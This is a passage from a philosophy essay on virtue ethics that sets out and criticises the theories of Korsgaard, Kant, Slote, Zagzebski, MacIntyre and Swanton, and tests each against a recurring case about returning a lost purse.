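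2. An action differs from a mere movement, such as a sneeze, because it comes from the person as a whole and not from some force inside her.
3. Human beings are aware of their impulses and can ask whether to act on them, so we need principles for deciding.
4. A principle has to cover more than the present moment. If someone just gave way to each impulse as it came, nothing would distinguish her from her impulses, and she would not be acting.
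5. So anyone who acts must act on principles that she can will as laws.
6. Such principles unify a person, much as a constitution makes a crowd of citizens into a city that can act. Good actions do this well and bad actions do it badly.

Korsgaard takes the comparison between a soul and a city from Plato's *Republic*, where a soul is just when its parts work together under the rule of reason. On her account, a virtue is an excellence at being an agent, someone who acts. So honesty is a virtue because it makes a person better at what we all have to do whenever we decide anything, whether or not it makes that person happy or helps the species.

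This gives Korsgaard an answer to McDowell's reasoning wolf. Deligiorgi notes that Korsgaard and McDowell both start from the idea that a creature able to reflect can question any impulse. Korsgaard would add that the wolf still has to decide, and that it cannot do so without accepting the standards for deciding well. Deligiorgi adds that Kant's own starting point is slightly different, because for him moral doubt comes from temptation, when someone who knows her duty begins to wonder whether doing right is really so special.

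The move to morality is the least secure part of the argument. A principle can be general and still selfish, since "take whatever you can get away with" covers every similar case. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public, so one person's reasons have force for others. When I plan for next week, I rely on my later self to accept my present reasons, and she thinks that two people who decide something together must share reasons in the same way. But a swindler considers his victim's reasons very carefully without sharing any of them. People who want to cooperate honestly must share reasons, but it is not clear that everyone who deals with other people must want honest cooperation.

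### A bad agent is still an agent

If acting badly means failing to be a unified agent, it seems that nobody acts badly. The thief's impulses would have moved his hands, and we could not blame *him*. Korsgaard answers that agency comes in degrees. A bad action is still an action, though a defective one, just as a badly built house is still a house. This deals with the question of blame, but she still has to show that bad people are always less unified than good ones.

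Some vicious people seem to be unified agents. A disciplined gangster may plan for years, control his temper and keep every agreement with his associates, while a kind man may keep changing his mind and forget his promises. Korsgaard discusses a similar figure, Plato's tyrant, whose whole life revolves around one obsession. She thinks his unity is false, because the obsession rules him and he does not rule himself. This is plausible for an addict, but less so for the gangster, who can consider his principles carefully and endorse them, unless she can rely on the claim that he ought to share his victims' reasons.

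David Enoch asks why anybody should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's demanding sense. In a 2006 paper he imagines someone who is content to be a "shmagent", doing everything agents do except aiming at whatever agency is supposed to aim at. Korsgaard replies that we cannot opt out of agency, because refusing to act is also something we do. Enoch thinks this proves less than it seems to, since someone forced to play chess may still have no reason to care about winning.

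The philosopher Kieran Setiya makes a more general case in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). He argues that no account of what it is to act for a reason could yield standards for what counts as a good reason. To do so, it would need a richer idea of agency than he accepts, for example that everyone who acts sees something good in what she does. He thinks that when someone takes a fact as his reason, he has a belief about what is moving him to act, but he need not think that it *ought* to move him. People sometimes do things deliberately while seeing nothing to be said for them. If this is all that acting for a reason involves, a cruel person can do it as fully as a kind one.

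Korsgaard could object that Setiya leaves out self-government, and that a man who merely watches what moves him is hardly acting. Acting in her sense may commit people to morality, but it is easier to opt out of, and the gangster might manage well without it. We cannot avoid acting in Setiya's sense, but that commits nobody to morality. Korsgaard needs one idea of agency that is unavoidable and also commits us to morality, and her argument has not clearly provided it.

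Since agency does not provide the standards of practical reason, Setiya explains good reasoning in terms of good character instead. He thinks that to reason well about what to do is just to think as a person of good character thinks. On this view, a kind woman's readiness to be moved by other people's needs is part of what good reasoning is, and her kindness does not depend on her reasoning well by some independent standard. This keeps virtue and reason closely connected, but it leaves Setiya to explain what makes a character good without appealing to reason.

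### The shopkeeper and the purse

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as an adult. Where there is plenty of trade, a fixed price is good business, so Kant sees no reason to suppose that the man acts from a principle of honesty or from any special love of his customers. He acts in conformity with duty but not *from* duty, and so his fair dealing has no moral worth.

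The frightened man who returns the purse is in the same position. His act is right because duty requires it, but he does it to protect himself. His honesty is probably even less reliable than the shopkeeper's, because the shopkeeper has a reason to keep his price fixed as long as he has customers to lose, while the frightened man's reason to return a purse disappears when no one is watching. Kant says that motives like these will only now and then produce what the law requires.

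The self-controlled passer-by is judged much more favourably here than by Aristotle or the Stoics. He acted from duty, and his strong desire for the money makes this easier to see. If he had returned the money cheerfully for the same reason, his act would have had no less worth.

It is hard to show by Kant's universal-law test that keeping the purse is wrong. Suppose the man's maxim is to keep whatever he finds when nobody can see him. If everyone did this, people would hold on to their purses more tightly but would still sometimes drop them, so he could still carry out his plan. The borrower's maxim, by contrast, would destroy the trust that his false promise depended on. The man may be unable to *will* a world where everyone keeps what they find, since he might lose a purse himself. But this is the argument about the prosperous man who helped nobody, and it gives only a wide duty, with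 some freedom over how much to do, while the duty to return the stranger's money seems stricter. The idea of humanity as an end gives a better explanation, because the finder treats the stranger's purse, and her plans for what is in it, as if they existed for his use.

That explanation also covers the man who is honest with his own people and robs outsiders, a hard case for both Foot and Aquinas. For Kant, the moral law protects every rational being, whatever their tribe or even their species. The man can still ask why he should accept that law, and Korsgaard's argument was supposed to answer him.

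Kant would also hesitate to praise the passer-by who seems to be simply honest. He says we can never be certain that a fear of disgrace did not secretly influence someone who seemed to act from duty alone. Even an honest man who gives the purse back in an empty street cannot be quite sure that the thought of being seen did not influence him.

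## Slote and Zagzebski: admirable motives and admirable people

The American philosophers Michael Slote and Linda Zagzebski treat admirability as basic, whereas Kant explained the goodness of a good will by its respect for the moral law. Slote holds that some motives are admirable in themselves, and that acts are right or wrong because of the motives they express. Zagzebski holds that we first find certain people admirable and then learn what virtue is by studying them.

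Both philosophers treat virtue as basic, so Gary Watson's first dilemma applies to them, and they need to explain why kindness is a virtue and cunning is not.

### Admirable motives

Slote calls a theory "agent-based" if it derives the moral status of acts entirely from the motives and character of the people who do them, and treats the goodness of those motives as basic. Hursthouse's theory fails the second condition because it explains the virtues by what human beings need to live well. According to van Zyl's *In defence of agent-based virtue ethics*, Slote turned away from theories like hers because he doubted that anyone could explain living well without mentioning right action, which would bring back the circularity Hursthouse tried to avoid.

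In *Morals from Motives* (2001), Slote holds that an act is right if it comes from a good motive, and acceptable if it at least does not come from malice or indifference to other people. A kind woman's act is right only if it expresses her kindness, as giving a cold drink to a desperately thirsty man might.

Pettigrove (2018), in *Alternatives to Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, describes several motives that Slote considers for this basic role. One is inner strength, or health of character. A defender could say that a generous man is admirable because he is strong enough not to cling to what he has. Slote objects that kindness and compassion would then be admirable only as signs of strength. This seems a good objection, since we can admire a timid man's compassion without thinking that he must be strong underneath.

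Another candidate is universal benevolence, the wish to make all human beings happy. Slote prefers caring, which leaves room for loving some people more than others. Most of us think a person should care about a stranger's suffering and care more about a friend's, even when she can't help either of them. Empathy is also central to caring, and some psychologists think children need it to develop real concern for others.

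On Slote's account, a virtuous person balances concern for herself, for the people close to her, and for human beings in general. His model is a father who loves each of his two children separately, rather than trying to maximize their total welfare, so he will not neglect one almost completely, even if the other needs him more or would gain more from his attention. Slote thinks love for our family and friends should balance concern for everybody else in a similar way, so that neither dwarfs the other.

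Slote also answers the question about kindness and cunning here. Besides appealing to our admiration for caring, he asks whether the judgements that follow from caring are more plausible than those that follow from strength. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium because it involves adjusting general claims and judgements about cases until they fit together.

Athanassoulis (2002), reviewing *Morals from Motives*, doubts that an account of how we ought to live can stop at an attitude that "makes sense to us". She adds that when Slote does give a reason for caring about others, he appeals to self-concern, arguing that love and friendship are among the great goods of life, so anyone who wants a full life has a reason to care about other people. She objects that concern for others is not quite genuine if it depends on concern for oneself. Slote can answer that he uses this argument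 only to show that caring is *rational*, not to explain why it is admirable. But then a person who does not already admire caring learns only that other people do, and that this fits their other judgements.

### What balance requires

Copp and Sobel argue that Slote's idea of balance gives little guidance. In their case, one of the father's children will not live to grow up unless he gives her nearly all his time. Plainly he should do so, and it would be absurd to say that he does wrong or that he cannot love both children. Slote would do better to say that the father's attitude is still balanced, although his time is not, and that he will at least regret how little he can do for the other child. This describes a loving father well. But if a balanced attitude can lead to such unequal care, telling the father to have one does not tell him how to divide his time.

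Copp and Sobel find the same problem in a choice between saving one's drowning spouse and saving five strangers. If balance is judged over a whole life, a woman could save her husband and do more for strangers later, or save the strangers and do more for her family later. It hardly seems to matter whether there are five strangers or five hundred, because she could make up for either loss afterwards. Some choices also come too late in life for the balance to be restored. And Copp and Sobel think a wife should not regard her husband's death as a loss to one group that she can offset by helping the rest of it.

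Slote could reply, as Hursthouse does to similar complaints, that hard choices need judgement and that no theory should settle them by formula. This is reasonable when the choice is between a husband and five strangers. It is less satisfactory with five hundred strangers, because the number surely ought to make some difference, and Slote has to explain why by describing the woman's motives. Athanassoulis makes a related point about fairness. A teacher may care a great deal about a student who will be distressed to fail, but love alone does not tell her that she must still give him the mark his work deserves.

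Copp and Sobel also suspect that Slote decides which motives are admirable by first deciding which acts are right. They imagine a man who would kill two strangers, but no more than two, to save someone he loves, and who would not kill two strangers to save a friend. His concerns have a sort of balance, but we don't admire him. We reach that verdict without learning much about his character, because we already think it would be wrong for him to kill the strangers. Slote wants to argue in the other direction, from the fault in the man's concerns to the wrongness of the killing. Slote can use judgements about acts while developing his theory, as a consequentialist can use them to decide which results count as good. But at some point he has to describe the right kind of caring without relying on them, and Copp and Sobel do not think he has done so.

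### The malicious prosecutor

If the motive decides whether an act is right, it seems nobody can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Slote discusses a case from Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian. A prosecutor does his duty by trying to convict a defendant he believes is guilty, but he acts out of malice. Most people would say he is right to prosecute, though his motive is ugly, but Slote says he acts wrongly.

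Slote denies that this leaves the prosecutor with no duty to prosecute. Suppose the prosecutor is so horrified by his own malice that he drops the case. Slote thinks this would probably show too little concern for his job and its role in society, so dropping the case would express a bad motive too. Since it would be wrong not to prosecute, he has a duty to do so. On this view, a person who does his duty acts rightly if he does it for the right reasons and wrongly if he does it for the wrong ones.

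Michael Brady argued in 2004 that this reply leads to a contradiction.

1. If the prosecutor drops the case, he expresses a bad motive, so dropping it is wrong.
2. A person has a duty to do something if it would be wrong for him not to do it.
3. So the prosecutor has a duty to prosecute.
4. But he would prosecute out of malice, so prosecuting is wrong as well.
5. So he also has a duty not to prosecute.

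Van Zyl agrees that Slote's own explanation fails. She proposes judging the act by the prosecutor's actual motive, but deciding what he *ought* to do by asking what a virtuous person would characteristically choose in his place. A virtuous prosecutor would bring the case because he cared about doing his job. The malicious prosecutor therefore ought to bring it too, although he acts wrongly when he does so out of malice.

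Her repair removes the contradiction, but it makes duty on Slote's account depend on what a virtuous person would do. This is the qualified-agent account that Hursthouse defends, so Slote inherits its difficulties with liars who are trying to reform. His own idea is now used only to judge how well the prosecutor acted, and Kant and Ross could already judge that without calling the prosecution wrong.

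A further problem is that someone whose motives are all bad seems unable to avoid doing wrong. Kawall (2014), in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*, borrows an example from Daniel Doviak in which a cruel man wants to hurt an innocent person and holds back only because he is afraid of being caught. He expresses cruelty if he attacks and cowardice if he holds back. Daniel Russell has suggested on Slote's behalf that "right" here means praiseworthy, and nobody would praise the man for his fear. But Kawall points out that, by Slote's standard, holding back is not even acceptable, although it is obviously what the man should do.

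Slote replies to this kind of objection by saying that a malevolent man can refrain from hurting someone, and that if he did, his act would not express his malevolence. Copp and Sobel answer that Slote cannot say this, because he judges an act by the person's total motivation, including general dispositions, and not just by the motive of the moment. Their example is Marisa Coulter in Philip Pullman's novel *The Amber Spyglass*, who is cold and cruel but loves her daughter and gives up her life to save her. Since Coulter's motivation as a whole is vicious, Slote would have to count even this sacrifice as wrong.

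Copp and Sobel suggest that Slote should judge an act only by the motives that actually brought it about. Coulter's sacrifice would then be admirable, because it came from love. A man who helped a friend by neglecting everybody else would still do wrong, since he would not have acted that way if he had cared more about other people. This is a clear improvement, but the theory would still condemn the malicious prosecutor, because he acts from malice. Fink, in *Acting with Good Intentions*, would judge people by their intentions, because they cannot freely choose their motives. The prosecutor can intend to see a guilty man convicted, whatever he feels about the man. But the more Slote relies on intentions, the less his theory differs from those he wanted to replace.

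### Admirable people

Zagzebski starts from admirable people and asks what they might do, so she does not say that the prosecutor acts wrongly. She complains that moral theories tend to begin with an idea such as happiness or the good will, and that philosophers then spend most of their time arguing about that idea. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), she proposes to begin with admiration, an emotion that most people already trust.

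Zagzebski models her theory on an account of how words refer to things, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. To talk about hammers, a person needs some idea of what a hammer is for. Words like "water" and "gold" work differently. Gold is whatever is the same element as *that*, where the speaker points to a piece of gold. People talked about gold for thousands of years without knowing its atomic structure, and some had false beliefs about it, but they were talking about the same metal that chemists later analysed. A speaker doesn't even need to be able to tell gold from brass, as long as other people can.

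Zagzebski thinks that we can refer to good people without knowing what makes them good, just as our ancestors could refer to water without knowing that it is H2O. Good people are people like *that*, and we pick them out because we admire them. To find out what makes them good, we observe them, read and tell stories about them, and study their psychology. On this view, we learn what the virtues are by investigation, so a philosopher cannot list them in advance. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010), Zagzebski compares a moral theory to a city map, which is useless to a visitor who cannot match anything on it to the streets around her. Admirable people, whom Zagzebski calls exemplars, help us find our place on the map.

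The rest of Zagzebski's theory depends on the people we admire. She holds that an aim is good because good people have it, not the other way round, so relieving pain is good because the people we admire aim at it. She defines a virtue as a deep and lasting acquired excellence that combines a settled motive with reliable success in achieving what the motive aims at. Most writers call her theory agent-based, but according to *Agent based Theories of Right Action*, no theory that requires success is agent-based, because even a reliable person can fail through bad luck.

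Zagzebski defines a wrong act by reference to the *phronimos*, Aristotle's word for a person of practical wisdom. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a wrong act is one that such a person "characteristically would not do, and he would feel guilty if he did". She treats this as equivalent to saying that it is not the case that he might do the act, that the act expresses a vice, or that it goes against what virtue requires. On her account, a duty is something that it is appropriate to feel guilty for not doing.

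The guilt condition answers the umbrella objection, because a sensible person would not feel guilty for leaving hers at home. It is less clear what the definition implies about the liar who keeps a list of his lies. A wise person would never keep such a list, but it would be odd to say she would feel guilty if she did. Zagzebski treats these two tests as if they always gave the same result.

### When admiration goes wrong

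People have admired conquerors, swindlers and cruel fathers, so Zagzebski defines exemplars as people we admire "upon reflection" (Birondo 2017, reviewing *Exemplarist Moral Theory*). In this reflection, according to Pettigrove, we notice that we no longer admire someone we used to, or that our neighbours do not share our admiration, and we try to make our responses more consistent. We may adopt rules about whom to admire and correct a feeling that breaks them, but if the feeling survives a lot of criticism, we may correct the rule instead. This helps Zagzebski explain why thoughtful people disagree about morality, since they grew up admiring different people and may reconcile their responses in different ways.

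One of Zagzebski's examples shows how badly admiration can mislead. The Gifford Lectures website lists her main exemplars as Confucius; Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer worker who hid Jews from the Nazis; and Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where people with and without learning disabilities live together. In 2020, the year after Vanier's death, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had manipulated at least six women into sexual relations, often while giving them spiritual guidance.

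Zagzebski's comparison with gold can account for some mistakes of this kind. People have mistaken iron pyrite for gold without the word "gold" coming to mean pyrite, and one false exemplar need not spoil the theory either. But a chemist can tell that pyrite is not gold by finding that it contains different elements, without consulting anybody's feelings about gold. When we learn what Vanier did, we stop admiring him because we think it is wrong to manipulate women who trust you. Zagzebski can say that we learned this from our contempt for people who do such things and our admiration for people who never would. That is possible, but then she is correcting one set of emotional responses with another, and she has no equivalent of the chemist's test.

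The difficulty becomes more serious if a whole community admires the wrong people. Suppose that warriors who enjoy killing prisoners are the heroes of every story a child hears. Reflection might make the community's admiration consistent without making it any better. Zagzebski holds that an exemplar's emotions are trustworthy because they fit the situations that arouse them, and that we should educate our own emotions to match. But the community picks its exemplars by the emotions it already has. *Moral Exemplarity* raises the related problem of how Zagzebski can account for revolutions that radically change people's views about who is an exemplar. With gold, we can say that people were always talking about the same metal. It is harder to say that people were always talking about the same thing when they said "good people" if one generation points to its warriors and the next to the prisoners.

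The phrase "people like that" also doesn't specify which similarities matter. Socha, Confucius and Vanier had many things in common, most of them unrelated to goodness. Chemists look for whatever explains how gold behaves, and someone studying admirable people could similarly look for whatever explains our admiration. But that would probably be their kindness, wisdom and courage, which we seem to have admired before we began the study.

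### Does rightness come first?

The most general objection to both philosophers is that virtuous people do certain things because those things are right. Copp and Sobel made it against Hursthouse with the example of the drowning woman. It is more serious for Slote and Zagzebski, who try to use motives and character to explain much more than she does. Slote even has to say that you would be wrong to save the woman if you were moved by malice towards the person who threw her in.

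Kawall (2009), in *In Defense of the Primacy of the Virtues*, tries to show that theories of this ambitious kind can survive the objection, which he divides into several arguments. One is that we usually find out that someone is honest by seeing her do honest things, so honest acts may seem to come first. Kawall answers that doctors usually find out about a disease from its symptoms, although the disease explains the symptoms. He is right that recognising a virtue is different from knowing its ground. This defeats the argument, but it does not show that honesty explains honest acts as a disease explains its symptoms.

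A critic can reply that a disease is more than a tendency to produce symptoms, while honesty may be only a tendency to do honest acts. Kawall compares honesty with love, which nobody thinks is just a readiness to send flowers and do other acts on a fixed list. We call those acts loving because people in love tend to do them, and sending the same flowers would be cruel if the sender meant to set off an allergy. Kawall suggests that we might likewise think of honesty as a love of truth and benevolence as a love of other people.

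The comparison explains well what makes an act loving, but it is less helpful about what makes an act right. It also supports the earlier point that a virtue shapes feelings and reasons as well as behaviour. A man who loves his wife and does what loving husbands commonly do may still be smothering her, and to see this we have to think about what is good for her. Likewise, the stranger's money belongs to her whether or not anybody in the street loves truth. Kawall says in a footnote that someone who saves a drowning person solely for a reward seems to do the right thing from a vicious motive, so he does not join Slote in making rightness depend on the agent's motives.

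Another argument is that we can see at once that torturing a puppy is wrong, without asking what a virtuous person would think. Kawall replies that we see this so easily because we already have some compassion. A modern adult immediately sees the Union Jack as a symbol of Britain, but only because of what she has learned, since there is no "Britishness" in the pattern itself. In the same way, our upbringing and natural sympathy may explain why cruelty strikes us as wrong. Kawall's reply shows that a strong immediate impression does not prove that the wrongness was there before anyone responded to it. The reply does not prove the opposite either, since someone who thinks compassion detects a real evil will also say that we need compassion to see it.

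One objection is that torturing a puppy is wrong because the puppy suffers, not because good people disapprove. Kawall thinks this objection confuses different meanings of "why is it wrong?" He imagines a believer who thinks that right acts are those God commands, and that God commands us to produce as much happiness as possible. She can say that torturing the puppy is wrong because God forbids it, because it fails to produce the most happiness, and because the puppy suffers terribly. These answers are compatible because the first explains what wrongness is, the second gives the general standard, and the third identifies what is wrong with this particular act. A virtue ethicist can likewise say that the act is wrong because of the puppy's pain, and that pain makes acts wrong because of how virtuous people respond to it.

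This is Kawall's best reply, and it clears virtue ethicists of the charge that they ignore the victim and think only about the virtuous spectator. But the objection can be raised again about the first kind of answer. Kawall accepts that pain is not morally bad until we bring in the responses of virtuous people, and that until then it is merely something we dislike. Many readers will find it easier to believe that the puppy's pain is already bad and that compassionate people understand this.

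Kawall's last main argument concerns a dilemma like the one Socrates puts to Euthyphro about the gods. If virtuous people have reasons for their approval, those reasons, and not the approval, seem to make acts right. If they have no such reasons, their approval seems arbitrary. Kawall answers with an analogy to colour. Light of about 570 nanometres looks yellow to us, and light of about 660 looks red. The boundaries between colours depend on human eyes, and a different animal might have no use for them. But nobody chooses to see a ripe tomato as red, and people with normal sight mostly agree. Approval could also be regular and shared without following any earlier standard. Unlike seeing a colour, though, approving of an act requires virtuous people to weigh one consideration against another. Kawall thinks they can do this by seeking a reflective equilibrium among their own concerns, and that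 their sense of justice will make them want to be consistent.

So the approval of virtuous people need not be capricious. But cruel people can be consistent too, and Kawall recognises that someone like Hitler would reach a very different equilibrium from someone like the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer. We therefore need a reason to treat Schweitzer's responses, rather than Hitler's, as authoritative. We can identify people with normal colour vision by testing whether they can tell apart the things that most people can, but we can't identify virtuous people by what most people approve of, since most people might be wrong.

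Kawall admits that he has yet to explain what makes a trait a virtue, which he calls a "rather large promissory note". He suggests two possible explanations. One appeals to human nature or flourishing, though he thinks that most existing versions, including Hursthouse's, already contain moral ideas and so would not serve his purpose. The other says that virtues are the traits we would value in members of a society if we were fully informed, including about the traits' probable effects. If we would value the traits for those effects, good results seem to be what makes them virtues. If we would value them for no further reason, the explanation returns to the position of Slote and Zagzebski, whose theories Kawall's argument was supposed to help.

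Kawall's replies therefore remove several quick objections to the idea that virtue comes first, but they give no positive reason to accept it. Zagzebski may be in a slightly better position than Slote, because she can agree that admiration detects something real in admirable people. She only has to insist that the value of everything else depends on their value. But the drowning woman's life seems worth saving even before anyone admirable has thought of saving it.

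### The returned purse

On Slote's account, the frightened man seems to act wrongly whether he returns the purse or keeps it. Although fear of being caught is not malice, Slote judges acts by total motivation, and a man who would have kept a stranger's money in an empty street seems largely indifferent to her. Slote's later definition, which Pettigrove quotes, supports the same conclusion, because it counts an act as wrong if it expresses a lack of full empathic concern for others.

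Copp and Sobel's amendment is more lenient, and counts the man's act as acceptable because he returned the purse only out of fear. His indifference did not cause him to return it, and if he had acted on that indifference, he would have kept it. On van Zyl's version, he does what he ought to do by returning the purse, but he still acts wrongly if his motive is vicious.

On Zagzebski's account, the frightened man does his duty by returning the dropped purse, because a wise person might return it and would feel guilty if she kept it. His act is not virtuous, though. But under one phrase in her definition, an act is also wrong if it expresses a vice, and his reason for returning the purse may well express one. Pettigrove avoids this problem by reading her as asking separately whether returning lost property is the *type* of act that an exemplar might do and whether this man's act expresses a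 good disposition. On that reading, she can say that he did the right thing for the wrong reason, which Slote cannot easily say.

Slote and Zagzebski may also disagree about the passer-by who badly wanted the money but gave it back because keeping it would be dishonest. According to Copp and Sobel, Slote has to treat honesty as admirable only insofar as it is part of balanced caring, so he would want to know whether the man's scruple included any concern for the stranger. Zagzebski does not have to fit honesty under caring. For her, it is enough that we admire the man on reflection and still admire him after comparing him with others.

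Slote can easily fault a man who is honest with his own people but robs outsiders, because balanced caring includes concern for human beings in general. But Slote included that concern only because he, like most of his readers, already thought that strangers matter. Zagzebski has to ask whom we admire, and the man's own people may admire him very much. She could hope that they would change their minds if they met the families he robbed and heard their stories. Some probably would, but others might admire him even more for the goods he brought home.

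## MacIntyre and Swanton: shared practices and the aim of each virtue

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) starts his account of virtue from the fact that different peoples have admired very different characters. *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract published in a journal the same year, compares several lists of virtues. Homer counted physical strength as an excellence because his model of a good man was a warrior. Aristotle's model was an Athenian gentleman, and he thought some virtues were out of reach of the poor. The New Testament praises humility, which Aristotle seems to have regarded as a vice. Benjamin Franklin added cleanliness and silence, and his maxim for chastity allowed sex for the sake of health.

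Each list depends on a theory. For Homer, a virtue enables someone to fill a social role. For Aristotle and the New Testament, it leads towards the proper end of human life, and for Franklin it brings success on earth and then in heaven. MacIntyre observes that each of these theories explains the virtues by something more basic. His own theory does the same, unlike those of Slote and Zagzebski, who try to make virtue basic. But in 1981 he did not want to rely on what he called Aristotle's "metaphysical biology", so he looked to activities that people carry on together.

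### Learning chess for candy

MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People achieve certain goods by trying to meet those standards, and in doing so they develop their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Football, farming, architecture and physics are practices, while throwing a ball skilfully, planting turnips and laying bricks are not.

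MacIntyre's main example is a clever seven-year-old who badly wants candy but has no wish to learn chess. MacIntyre offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for each win, and always plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child now tries to win, but has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes that in time the child will discover what chess itself has to offer, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. Once the child plays for those things, cheating would hurt only the child.

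Candy is an external good, like money and fame. There are always other ways to get such goods, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. The goods internal to chess come only from playing chess or something very like it, and only people with experience of the game can judge them. When someone achieves them, other players gain as well. MacIntyre's examples from other practices are J. M. W. Turner, who transformed the painting of the sea, and W. G. Grace, who transformed batting in cricket.

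MacIntyre first defines a virtue as an acquired quality that tends to enable us to achieve the goods internal to practices, and without which we effectively cannot achieve them. Honesty qualifies because nobody improves at chess or physics without facing the truth about bad moves and failed experiments. Justice qualifies because a practice depends on people getting the credit they deserve, so a professor who marks one student down for having dandruff has stopped treating him as a fellow member of the class. Courage qualifies because people who care about a practice must sometimes take risks for it.

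These explanations partly answer Watson's second dilemma, in which he asked for facts that favour honesty without already being moral. Anyone can check whether physics would survive if physicists routinely invented their results. It is less clear that practices need the virtues themselves. MacIntyre concedes that a great violinist may be vicious and a great chess player mean-spirited. He replies that such people depend on the virtues of others, and that they miss the internal goods which may reward even mediocre players. The first point makes them free riders, like Foot's wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. The second is hard to believe of a grandmaster who swindles his landlord but would never cheat at the board, since he seems to miss none of the internal goods of chess. MacIntyre would deny that this man has the virtue of honesty, because he holds that nobody can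 be truthful only on occasion. But if the man lacks the virtue and still plays as chess requires, then chess evidently requires something less than the virtue.

MacIntyre has a better argument from institutions. Chess needs clubs and medicine needs hospitals, and these institutions have to raise money and hand out status, so they tend to put external goods first. He thinks practices could not resist this pressure without people who are just, brave and truthful, though he expects these virtues will often keep such people from becoming rich or famous. A hospital can perhaps get by with doctors who are honest only about medicine, but they will be of little help when its accounts are false.

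### A whole life and a tradition

Practices also conflict, and the standards of painting and family life could not settle whether Paul Gauguin should leave his family and paint in Polynesia. Some virtues cannot be fully explained by practices either. A patient teacher perseveres with a slow pupil, but whether she should ever give up depends on how much teaching matters compared with everything else. Constancy, which Jane Austen thought the other virtues required, applies to a whole life rather than to any one activity.

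MacIntyre therefore adds a second stage. He argues that a human life has the unity of a story, the story of a quest for the good. The virtues are also the traits that keep us on this quest and help us learn what we are looking for. He concludes, provisionally, that the good life consists in seeking the good life. He means that people on a quest, unlike people searching for gold, learn what their goal is by facing dangers and temptations along the way. That may be true of many lives, but it gives Gauguin little help, since he could have called either choice the next step in his quest.

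The third stage concerns traditions. People begin their search from a particular family, city and history, whose debts and expectations they inherit. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* quotes him as denying that anybody can have the virtues except as part of a tradition. So to be a virtue, a trait must help people to achieve the goods of practices, sustain a good life as a whole, and keep a living tradition in order.

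### Evil practices and rival traditions

If virtues are whatever sustains practices, an evil practice might have virtues too. Critics suggested torture, since torturers could have standards of skill and might need patience and loyalty. MacIntyre doubted that torture fits his definition of a practice, but his reply did not depend on this. He agreed that there may be evil practices and that good ones can do harm. In his view, courage sometimes sustains injustice, and loyalty has strengthened murderous aggressors. He therefore accepts that the desperado can be courageous, which Aquinas and Hursthouse deny.

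MacIntyre replies that defining the virtues by practices does not commit anyone to approving of every practice. We can learn what justice is from chess and farming, then use it to condemn another practice. He adds that a morality of virtues needs a moral law alongside it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes justice more than a quality that practices need. If we can use justice to condemn a flourishing practice, the authority of justice must come from somewhere else, presumably from the later stages of his account. Those stages rely on traditions, which can also be evil.

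The same question arises about differences between societies. Lutheran pietists taught their children always to tell everybody the truth. According to MacIntyre, traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell the truth to strangers, who might use it for witchcraft against the family. Many of us learned to lie to elderly great-aunts about their new hats. He thinks all these codes acknowledge the virtue of truthfulness, and that practices could flourish under any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument from Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, who holds that cultures understand the virtues differently but the virtues themselves are not relative to culture. This view accounts well for the lie to the great-aunt, but it leaves open whether a code against telling strangers the truth is merely a different understanding of truthfulness or a worse one.

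According to a review in The New York Review of Books, a reader could easily have taken *After Virtue* for a defence of cultural relativism, but MacIntyre's next book, *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), showed this reading to be a serious error. In it he argued that a tradition can fail by its own standards. Its members may run into problems they cannot solve, and find that a rival tradition solves them and explains why their own could not. This is an alternative to relativism, but it works only if the members feel the problem, and a tradition that robs strangers and prospers may never have a crisis about it.

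MacIntyre later gave up trying to do without biology. *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes it, is about people's social needs and debts, and how communities help people become able to reason independently. Everyone starts life helpless, and most people will be helpless again through illness, injury or age. We need others to look after us without first calculating what we can repay, so we need virtues both of giving and of receiving. MacIntyre (2008) went further in *What More Needs to Be Said?*, writing that human beings have an end by their nature and that questions about how to act have true or false answers only because of this. He said that *After Virtue* had explained the idea of an end inadequately because he was trying to avoid metaphysics. He also accepted the philosopher Russell Keat's complaint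 that he had neglected goods, such as friendship, that are neither internal nor external to practices.

These changes bring his theory close to those of Foot and Aquinas. The emphasis on dependence is an improvement because it gives us a reason to care about people who can do nothing for us, including strangers in urgent need. It also makes practices less important. People still usually learn the virtues in practices, but whether a trait is a virtue now depends mainly on what human beings need.

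### The rules a community needs

MacIntyre offers no formula for right action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names him with Anscombe as a forerunner of philosophers who think virtue ethics should not look for one. But in *After Virtue* he argues that a community needs prohibitions as well as virtues. He imagines people founding a school, a hospital or a city, who will have to praise the qualities that help them achieve their common good. They will also have to forbid acts such as killing the innocent, theft, perjury and betrayal, because these destroy the relationships that make any common project possible.

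A member can therefore fail the community without breaking a rule, by being too lazy or timid to contribute much. His vices may even keep him from breaking one, since cowardice can stop a man from committing murder. A person with many virtues can also break a rule, and murder by a brave and modest man is as bad an offence as murder by a coward. The law still depends on virtue in one respect, because laws are general and only a just person can see how to apply them to an unusual case.

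Like Foot, MacIntyre thinks that some acts are wrong whatever the character of the person who does them. He explains more clearly than she does why a community would forbid theft among its members, but his explanation gives them no reason not to steal from people outside their project.

### What each virtue is about

Christine Swanton, a New Zealand philosopher, begins with the virtues most people already recognise and asks what each involves. In *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View* (2003), she rejects the idea that one ground, such as happiness, explains them all. She describes a virtue in four parts. The field is the area of life the virtue concerns, and the basis is the feature of that field it responds to. The mode is how it responds, and the target is what it aims at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates these parts with courage and generosity.

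| | Courage | Generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Field | What might harm us | Sharing time, talent and property |
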